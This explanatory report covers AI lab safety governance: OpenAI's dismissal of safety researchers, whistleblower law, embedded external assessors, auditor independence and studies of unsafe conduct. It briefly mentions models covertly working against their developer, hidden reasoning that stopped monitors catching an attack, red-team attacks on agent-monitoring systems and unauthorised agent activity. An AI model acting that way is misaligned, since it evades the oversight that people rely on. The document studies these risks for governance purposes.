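The people still at OpenAI mostly can't see the investigation file. They know that three colleagues who regularly talked to outside safety experts lost their jobs, and that the company won't fully explain why. Each has to decide what that means for their own work.

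Suppose a colleague thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI is telling the truth and a 20 per cent chance that it is punishing contact with evaluators. If she thinks such contact would carry a 10 per cent risk of dismissal in the second case, her overall risk is 2 per cent. With $1.5 million in unvested shares, her expected loss from talking to an evaluator is $30,000.

She may hesitate even if she is certain OpenAI is telling the truth, because she doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong and might do it too.

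OpenAI could reduce this second fear without discussing the dismissals, by publishing clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules, and thezvi called them "a key early test". The terms for outside assessors, announced in November, would reduce it only partly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. This rule is reasonably clear, but it won't reassure an employee who is afraid of the company.

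There is little direct evidence that people have gone quiet. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he has a stake in the dispute and didn't name anyone. thezvi observed that no one at OpenAI had commented, while outsiders mostly sided with the researchers. Staff could have stayed silent because they were afraid, because lawyers told them to, or because they knew nothing.

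A count of safety reports would be better evidence. OpenAI could compare how many its staff filed in the three months before 1 October and the three months after. A similar count at another lab would help separate the effect of the dismissals from that of other events that autumn. Even then, fewer reports could mean fewer problems. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held anything back would be easier to interpret.

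### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI researchers had not seemed especially timid before October. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI and that Wang coined the term "pacing". In a post that thezvi quotes, Wang put the total at 1,386, which he guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees.

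Staff also seem to have had some influence. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it in several states. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, several employees publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns and kept their jobs, at least for now.

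This is good evidence that many lab employees felt able to criticise the direction of their industry. But signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than objecting alone. If OpenAI had punished one of its 394 signatories at random to deter the others, each would have faced a risk of about 0.25%. Korbak was the only technical contact named for the METR inquiry, so he did not have the protection of numbers.

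The letter also asked governments to act and didn't accuse any one employer of breaking its rules. By September, Altman and Amodei had both endorsed the idea of pacing, which made the signers' position even safer. By contrast, an employee who says her own team restarted a dangerous test too soon is accusing particular colleagues, perhaps including her manager, and relying on information that the company may consider secret.

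The letter also came out more than two months before the dismissals, so we can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's staff felt as free afterwards. A later letter from current employees about OpenAI's own conduct would be a much better test.

### Whether SB 53 would protect the researchers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, and was in force throughout these events. Its main protection against retaliation covers only staff who deal with critical safety risks. Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Two of the three had investigated the Hugging Face breach. All three therefore have a reasonable claim to be covered.

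The harder question is whether the researchers told anyone covered by the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* says the Act protects disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who deal with compliance. METR and Redwood aren't on that list. OpenAI had invited them to investigate, but that doesn't make a conversation with them a protected report.

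Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive fit the law better, since they took place inside the company, but their content might still not qualify. According to CalMatters' summary of the act, an employee can use the anonymous internal channel if she believes in good faith that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A proposal about how labs should design future models may be too general to meet that test, while a warning that one model's hidden reasoning had stopped monitors from catching an attack would be much more likely to meet it.

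The researchers would also have to connect a protected report with their dismissal, and OpenAI says it dismissed them for another reason. Their letter doesn't mention any report to the attorney general or a federal agency. On the public facts, SB 53 probably doesn't protect the contacts that OpenAI reportedly objected to. The law might protect the researchers if OpenAI actually dismissed them for specific warnings they gave inside the company. A court could then examine the undisclosed "breach of trust", and CalMatters notes that an employee who wins such a case can recover attorney's fees.

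The act at least makes it harder for a lab to keep staff ignorant of their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that employers can meet the duty to inform staff by giving them a yearly written notice, which employees must acknowledge. Companies must also send officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports made through the anonymous channel. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticizes the law but welcomes the secure channel and the posting of rights in workplaces.

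### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would cover more people, protecting current and former employees and contractors whatever their job. They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger wasn't catastrophic.

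| Who hears the concern | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A manager able to deal with it | Protected | Protected |
| A federal regulator | Protected | Protected |
| A member of Congress | Probably protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist, or the public | Not listed | Not listed |

The federal bill therefore has the same gap for the contacts in dispute at OpenAI. Its rule on proof, borrowed from an aviation whistleblower law, would help an employee whose employer had mixed motives. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

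A researcher who wins a case under the bill could get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Doubling the lost pay helps less if she quickly finds another well-paid job, because she then loses little pay. The bill doesn't mention shares. A court might treat unvested shares as lost pay or as another loss to compensate, but it would be better for the bill to cover them explicitly, because they are the largest part of what many researchers could lose.

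The bill would also prevent companies from using a contract to waive these rights. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deters current and former staff from disclosing information to the government. Under the bill, an exit agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 could not lawfully stop someone from going to a regulator. But it could probably still forbid them to criticise the company in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

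Senator Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the next Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so a member of the new majority could easily reintroduce it.

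## Outside assessors working inside the labs

While OpenAI was investigating its researchers' contacts with outside evaluators, it was negotiating to bring more evaluators in. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded assessors, and by mid-November both had signed agreements, on very different terms.

### The September promises

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has had outside evaluators test its models to confirm or add to the evidence about what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outsiders also check the labs themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted each lab to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the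 lab follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman liked the idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

The two sides then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have lab staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted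 to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

The companies' fear is partly justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key was only for public models, and METR said it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Assessors may also need to see trade secrets, as with the readability of Astra's reasoning.

### What each lab agreed to

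Anthropic announced its terms for METR's evaluators on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The six may not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

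OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms from OpenAI and the assessors. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI opens to it | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports, after redactions |
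| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Nothing about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models in training, to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

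Apollo's task is the most fully specified. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining OpenAI, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. If all four held up, they would make a good part of a safety case.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's account of a skipped test could therefore lead Apollo to investigate, but the account might never appear in the report.

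Anthropic gave METR considerably more.

| Term | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | A separate technical question for each assessor |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use | Selected models and records, with no access to Slack |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
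| Interviews | Staff encouraged to share information | For Apollo and Transluce, staff approved in advance |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information |
| Reply to redactions | METR may publicly call them excessive | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo has better terms at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic, at least on publication.

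### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is based on published terms that anyone can check.

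I think the most serious criticism is Mowshowitz's, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list. In July the weak point was what people did with alerts, and an assessor who studies only a model's training run could miss a similar failure.

All three researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised much more. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

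OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. Standards are indeed lacking, which is a fair reason to start small. But that doesn't explain why the access falls short of the pledge, because no standard is needed to compare an assessor's access with an employee's, which includes Slack.

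The programme may still come closer to what Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would cover how test results influence release decisions. This would be the first time an outsider has examined that part of OpenAI's release gate from inside the company.

### What assessors can and cannot add to a gate

Assessors can find things that staff have missed. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a lab's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic in March, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI in the autumn. Both exercises turned up vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. Such vulnerabilities are serious at OpenAI, which has relied heavily on these monitors to catch misbehaviour during research since the July breach.

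Working inside a lab also lets an assessor check more. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR worked partly from five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. That approach depends on asking the right questions, whereas an assessor with employee-level access can look through the records and find things nobody thought to ask about.

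Even so, Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about the whole lab, since six people can read only a small part of what it produces. But the monitoring exercises suggest that one or two people can do useful work on a single system if they choose one that matters.

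An assessor also makes it riskier for a lab to hide a problem. The technology site TNW reports that Von Arx and another researcher, searching the open web in August, found two months of unauthorised agent activity on a public wiki. As outsiders, they could find it only because the traces were public. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

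Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a lab $50 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $200 million. The lab's expected loss is smaller if it hides the incident, as long as the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. If assessors raise that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, disclosing becomes the better choice for the lab. The effect is much weaker if the lab can redact the incident from the report or keep assessors away from the people who know about it.

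Neither programme, as the companies have described it, gives assessors the right to make decisions, so their effect on safety depends on what managers do with the findings. The first invented gate at the start had coverage of 0.9, detection of 0.7 and action of 0.8. If an assessor catches half the problems that staff miss, detection rises to 0.85, and the share of unsafe work stopped rises from 50 to 61 per cent. If managers acted on only one problem in 20, the same assessor would raise the share from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent.

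Publication can make managers more willing to act, but it often comes too late. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November. The UK institute's unfavourable results for Astra also appeared after Astra's release. A lab that doesn't want to give outsiders a veto could still promise to answer a serious finding in writing before the work continues. Management would still make the decision, but there would be a record of who had known about the problem.

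### Payment, access and the choice of assessor

An auditor that depends on the company it audits has a reason to go easy on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for dealing with this. Miles Brundage once led OpenAI's policy research and now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI audits (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). His co-authors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know auditing work well but also have an interest in how much of it labs commission.

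Payment is the most familiar problem. METR avoids most of it by refusing payment for risk assessments, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that labs give it free use of their models. In August METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The roughly $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face inquiry is less than 1 per cent of that.

Other assessors have closer ties to the labs. Anthropic says its evaluators should have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. But one evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty probably could not meet a strict version of this requirement.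 Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for the lab's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

Dependence on access is harder to avoid, and it affects METR too. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They volunteered this and stood by their findings. But if well-funded evaluators who take no fee feel this pressure, a small firm that needs the contract will probably feel it more.

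The labs also choose their assessors. Suppose five qualified groups are available, and there is an even chance that each would publish a harsh report. The chance that all five would is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵), so a lab that can tell which groups would be harsh will almost always find a gentler one, without bribing or threatening anyone.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with labs.
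- Standard terms of engagement prevent a lab from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between labs and auditors, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- Someone other than the audited company pays, under models that still need working out.
- A separate body accredits auditors and can revoke the accreditation, much as an American oversight board supervises the auditors of listed companies.

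The last of these would help most with auditors' dependence on access, because a lenient auditor would then have something to lose too. Changing who pays auditors would do little for METR, which already takes no fees.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth level. METR's position at Anthropic looks fairly close to the second level. OpenAI's four assessments, even taken together, are too narrow to reach that level because none covers the company's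 decisions.

### Frameworks too vague to audit

An auditor can check whether a lab keeps its promises only if they are specific enough for a breach to be clear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of developer and criterion.

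Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use at other companies.

The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who may advise and challenge management, internal audit, the board's role, and risk culture, which is close to safety climate in the sense used here. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but the best available practices would have earned 75, the widest gap in the study. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25 for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal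 audit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and noted that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause.

The ranking means more than the absolute scores because the benchmark is demanding and builds on an earlier proposal by some of the same people. A bigger limitation is that the study grades documents rather than conduct. A lab's documents may leave out careful work or describe work that it doesn't do. Within months of coming first, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Risk culture is especially hard to grade from documents because it depends on what staff believe their managers will do when safety delays a launch. An embedded assessor could ask staff about this, if the lab let the assessor choose whom to ask.

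### Voluntary and compulsory checks

Everything OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged so far is voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on 29 September. According to the text Mowshowitz reproduces, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire or partner with an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign.

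The Accord doesn't specify what an auditor may see or publish. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitment, which is plausible, because the outside check concerns whether controls and monitoring work as intended. No regulator can enforce the Accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its most useful provision may be the companies' promise to meet regularly to set common standards. Mowshowitz thinks this gives them practical protection from antitrust complaints, which had made labs wary of such talks.

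States are starting to require audits. Illinois' SB 315 makes them compulsory from 2028, so they remain voluntary there through 2027, and California adopted audit laws in 2026. A legal duty helps most with assessors' dependence on labs for access, since a lab that disliked its last audit can't cancel the next one. But if the law doesn't settle who chooses the auditor, the lab can pick a lenient one.

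Compulsory audits could also give companies a reason to promise less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic has written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, an auditor who checked Anthropic only against that document could find full compliance and learn nothing about how staff use unreleased models.

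The Decoder reports that Amodei now considers transparency laws such as SB 53 and SB 315 insufficient. He has called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. That agency would have the decision-making power that embedded assessors lack. But inspections before a model's release would have missed the July hacking test, just as a release gate would have.

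## Studies that compare people with institutions as causes of unsafe conduct

If an auditor finds that a researcher skipped a required test, the lab can replace her or change the deadlines and rewards she worked under. The better remedy depends on how much of the problem came from her and how much from the lab. Psychologists and management researchers have studied similar questions for decades in factories, banks and universities. Much of their evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many smaller studies.

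Most of these studies report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose carefulness and safe conduct both follow a bell curve. If they correlate at 0.2, someone more careful than average has a 56 per cent chance of behaving more safely than average. At 0.5, which counts as strong in this field, the chance is only 67 per cent.

### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

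Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. They sorted the causes into the person (the apple), the moral issue (the case) and the organisation (the barrel). Barends, Capezio and colleagues (2019) rate the size of these and related effects in *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations*, a review for the British human resources body CIPD. They call an effect small if it shows up only on careful examination, and moderate if a careful observer could see it unaided.

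| Group | Factor | Unethical choices | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical outlook | More | Moderate |
| Person | Belief that right and wrong depend on the situation | More | Moderate |
| Person | Tendency to blame outside events | More | Small |
| Issue | Harm is likely, soon or close to home | Fewer | Moderate |
| Issue | Colleagues agree that the act is wrong | Fewer | Moderate |
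| Organisation | Climate of self-interest | More | Moderate |
| Organisation | Climate of concern for others or respect for rules | Fewer | Moderate |
| Organisation | Code of conduct exists | Hardly any difference | Very small |
| Organisation | Company enforces its code | Fewer | Moderate |

On these ratings, neither the person nor the organisation is clearly the stronger cause of unsafe conduct. The findings on the moral issue are worrying for AI research because the harm from a skipped test may be unlikely, years away and spread over strangers, so a researcher gets few of the cues that make people careful.

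The result on codes is the most relevant to lab rules. A frontier safety framework is a kind of code, and publishing one may do little unless staff see the company act on it, such as by delaying a launch after a missed test. But researchers usually measure enforcement by asking employees whether their company enforces its code. Companies that enforce their codes probably also hire and train differently, and employees who respect the rules may be more likely to think that others do too. The true effect of enforcement could therefore be smaller than the correlation implies.

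Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that several factors were better predictors of what people did than of what they said they intended to do. They suggested that people sometimes act on an "ethical impulse" instead of weighing costs and benefits. If so, a tired engineer might dismiss an alert at midnight without calculating anything, and calculations like those for the hypothetical researcher choosing between a safety bonus and her shares would describe only some decisions.

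Barends and colleagues list stronger evidence for some institutional causes, including randomised experiments. They rate the effect of monitoring and direct supervision as large. Very hard goals combined with financial rewards made people slightly more likely to cheat, especially when they fell just short, which fits the finding that injuries rise when profits are close to target. In one experiment, people were more lenient towards misconduct by top performers, which would be dangerous at a lab with a few famous researchers. In others, leaders who had to account for their actions were more likely to disapprove of subordinates' misconduct, but not when they benefited from it, as an executive whose shares gain from a launch would.

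The review has two important gaps. Barends and colleagues excluded studies of research misconduct and whistleblowing. They also set out to include only studies with medium or large effects, so their list is a poor guide to which popular remedies do nothing. For example, they recommend moral reminders. In the best-known experiment on these, students reportedly cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories in 2018 and didn't find the effect.

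Personality seems to matter more for workplace deviance, which includes stealing from an employer and insulting colleagues. *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates*, another meta-analysis, found that some of the strongest correlations were with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while correlations with how fairly the organisation treated people were small to moderate. Careful hiring might therefore help more against sabotage than against skipped tests, since few people skip a test out of malice.

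### Safety climate and accidents

Unsafe conduct at an AI lab is probably more like unsafe conduct in a factory than like theft, because staff in both places usually want to avoid harm but also have a schedule to meet. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of people at work, including miners, nuclear and chemical workers, and hospital staff. One of the studies covered 920 people in university laboratories.

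Their main institutional measure was safety climate, which researchers usually assess by asking workers whether managers act on hazards, whether supervisors encourage safe work, and whether the workload forces people to take shortcuts. One worker's answers show her own perception of the climate. For a group's climate, researchers average the answers of a crew or company if its members largely agree.

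Christian and colleagues kept safe behaviour separate from accidents, because accidents depend partly on luck. They corrected the correlations for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw figures.

| Factor | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 | Too few samples |
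| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Risk taking | −0.28 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| General quality of leadership | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Safety climate, as one worker sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Safety climate, shared by a group | 0.51 | −0.39 |

Christian and colleagues found that knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, followed closely by climate. Personality had a weaker link. Group climate had the strongest association with accidents.

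That last comparison is not entirely fair, because the personality figures are for individuals and the figure of −0.39 is for groups. Among individuals, climate was less strongly linked to accidents than conscientiousness was.

Averaging could explain much of the difference between the two climate figures. Whether one worker has an accident this year is mostly luck, but luck partly cancels out over a crew. If everyone in a crew of ten works in the same climate, and accidents otherwise strike at random, a correlation of −0.14 among individuals becomes about −0.41 among crews, even though the climate's effect on each worker is the same. Christian and colleagues suggest that a perception shared by a whole group has more influence on its members. Both explanations could be true, but averaging alone can produce a gap of this size.

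The figures for behaviour have a different weakness. In 30 of the 31 samples that compare individual climate with safe behaviour, workers rated their own behaviour. Someone who likes her employer may rate both her manager and herself generously. Christian and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because climate correlated slightly better with official accident records than with accidents that workers reported in surveys. That is reassuring about accidents but less so about behaviour, for which they had almost no independent ratings of individuals.

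Official records are also incomplete. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a US government report suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment or the loss of a reward. A good safety climate could make people more willing to report, which would make well-run workplaces look worse in the records than they are. The real link between climate and accidents would then be stronger than the measured one.

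Christian and colleagues found that group climate correlated at 0.59 with safety participation, which means voluntary acts such as speaking up, helping a colleague work safely or blowing the whistle. It correlated at 0.40 with compliance, which means following compulsory rules. This may be the most useful result for AI labs. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance, but it makes sense. A lab can order staff to run a test and check that they did, but it can't easily order someone to mention an odd result that no test was looking for.

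Christian and colleagues also tested a model in which climate and conscientiousness affect motivation, climate and motivation affect knowledge, and motivation and knowledge affect behaviour, which affects accidents. The first version fitted the data only moderately well. They added the link from motivation to knowledge, partly because of patterns in the data, and the fit improved. Because they adjusted the model to fit the data, it needs a test on new data. They also assumed values for two of its correlations. The model describes a plausible route from climate to accidents but does not establish that climate comes first.

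### What academic researchers admit

Academic researchers resemble AI lab staff more than miners do. They work with little supervision and compete to be first, and their colleagues may find it hard to tell whether an analysis was careful or just convenient.

The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity asked academics about their research conduct over the previous three years. Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,813 replies, from about a fifth of those invited. They estimated that 4.3 per cent of respondents had fabricated data or results and 4.2 per cent had falsified them. About half admitted frequently engaging in at least one less serious questionable practice, such as not submitting studies with negative results.

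Few people will admit fabrication, even in an anonymous survey, so the researchers used a method called randomised response. Suppose each person privately rolls a die. On a one she must answer yes, on a six she must answer no, and on anything else she answers truthfully. A yes no longer incriminates her, because she may have rolled a one. If 4.3 per cent of people have fabricated data, the expected share of yes answers is

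1/6 + 4/6 × 4.3% ≈ 19.5%

and the researchers can work backwards from 19.5 per cent to 4.3 without knowing who did what.

An AI lab or an embedded assessor could use the same method to ask staff whether they had skipped a required test or ignored an alert. But the die adds a lot of noise. With 200 replies, the standard error on a true rate of 4.3 per cent would be about 4 percentage points, too large to distinguish the rate from zero. The method works better for common lapses. If 30 per cent of staff had skipped a test, the estimate from 200 replies would usually fall between 20 and 40 per cent.

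Both personal and institutional factors predicted what the Dutch academics admitted. Gopalakrishna and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship and a figure below 1 means a factor goes with less misconduct. For fabrication or falsification, belief in the norms of science had an odds ratio of 0.79, though the uncertainty range reached 1, and belief that reviewers would detect misconduct had a ratio of 0.62. Publication pressure had a ratio of 1.22 for frequent questionable practices, which PhD candidates and junior researchers were also more likely to report.

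The detection figure fits the case for outside checks at labs. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who fabricated data and got away with it has learned that reviewers don't notice.

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) avoided self-reports by studying retracted papers, which are usually retracted because of misconduct. They compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 other papers from the same journals and issues. Retractions were more likely in countries without national policies on research misconduct, in countries that paid researchers cash for publications, and early in a researcher's career. Productive researchers and those in countries with a reputation for strong publication pressure were less likely to have a paper retracted.

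The finding on national policies is encouraging evidence for rules. If policies only made institutions better at catching misconduct, countries with them should have had more retractions, all else being equal. But these countries may also train their researchers better or have older traditions of open criticism, and the study can't fully separate those influences from the effects of the policies.

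The two studies measured pressure and misconduct differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about publication pressure. The Dutch researchers asked people how much pressure they felt and whether they cut corners. Fanelli and colleagues inferred pressure from output and country, and counted only conduct bad enough to end in a retraction. A researcher who publishes ten papers a year may feel less pressure than a colleague who is struggling to publish one. Pressure might also encourage people to leave out an inconvenient result without driving many of them to invent data. The smaller lapses may matter more for a lab, since a release decision can go wrong when several people each leave out something minor.

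### Why correlations cannot divide the blame

A correlation depends on how much a factor varies among the people studied, as well as on how much it affects them, so the group of factors with the larger correlations is not necessarily the main cause.

Suppose a person's safe conduct is the sum of her carefulness, her team's climate and luck, so one more point of either carefulness or climate improves her conduct by one point. Carefulness and climate are unrelated, and luck has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. Two researchers study different samples.

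| | Many labs that hire similar people | One lab with varied staff and similar teams |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of carefulness | 1 | 2 |
| Spread of climate | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation of carefulness with conduct | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of climate with conduct | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first researcher concludes that institutions matter most and the second that people do, although both calculated correctly and people and institutions have equal effects in both samples. Leading labs recruit from a fairly narrow group, so a study across labs could easily understate how much careless hiring would matter.

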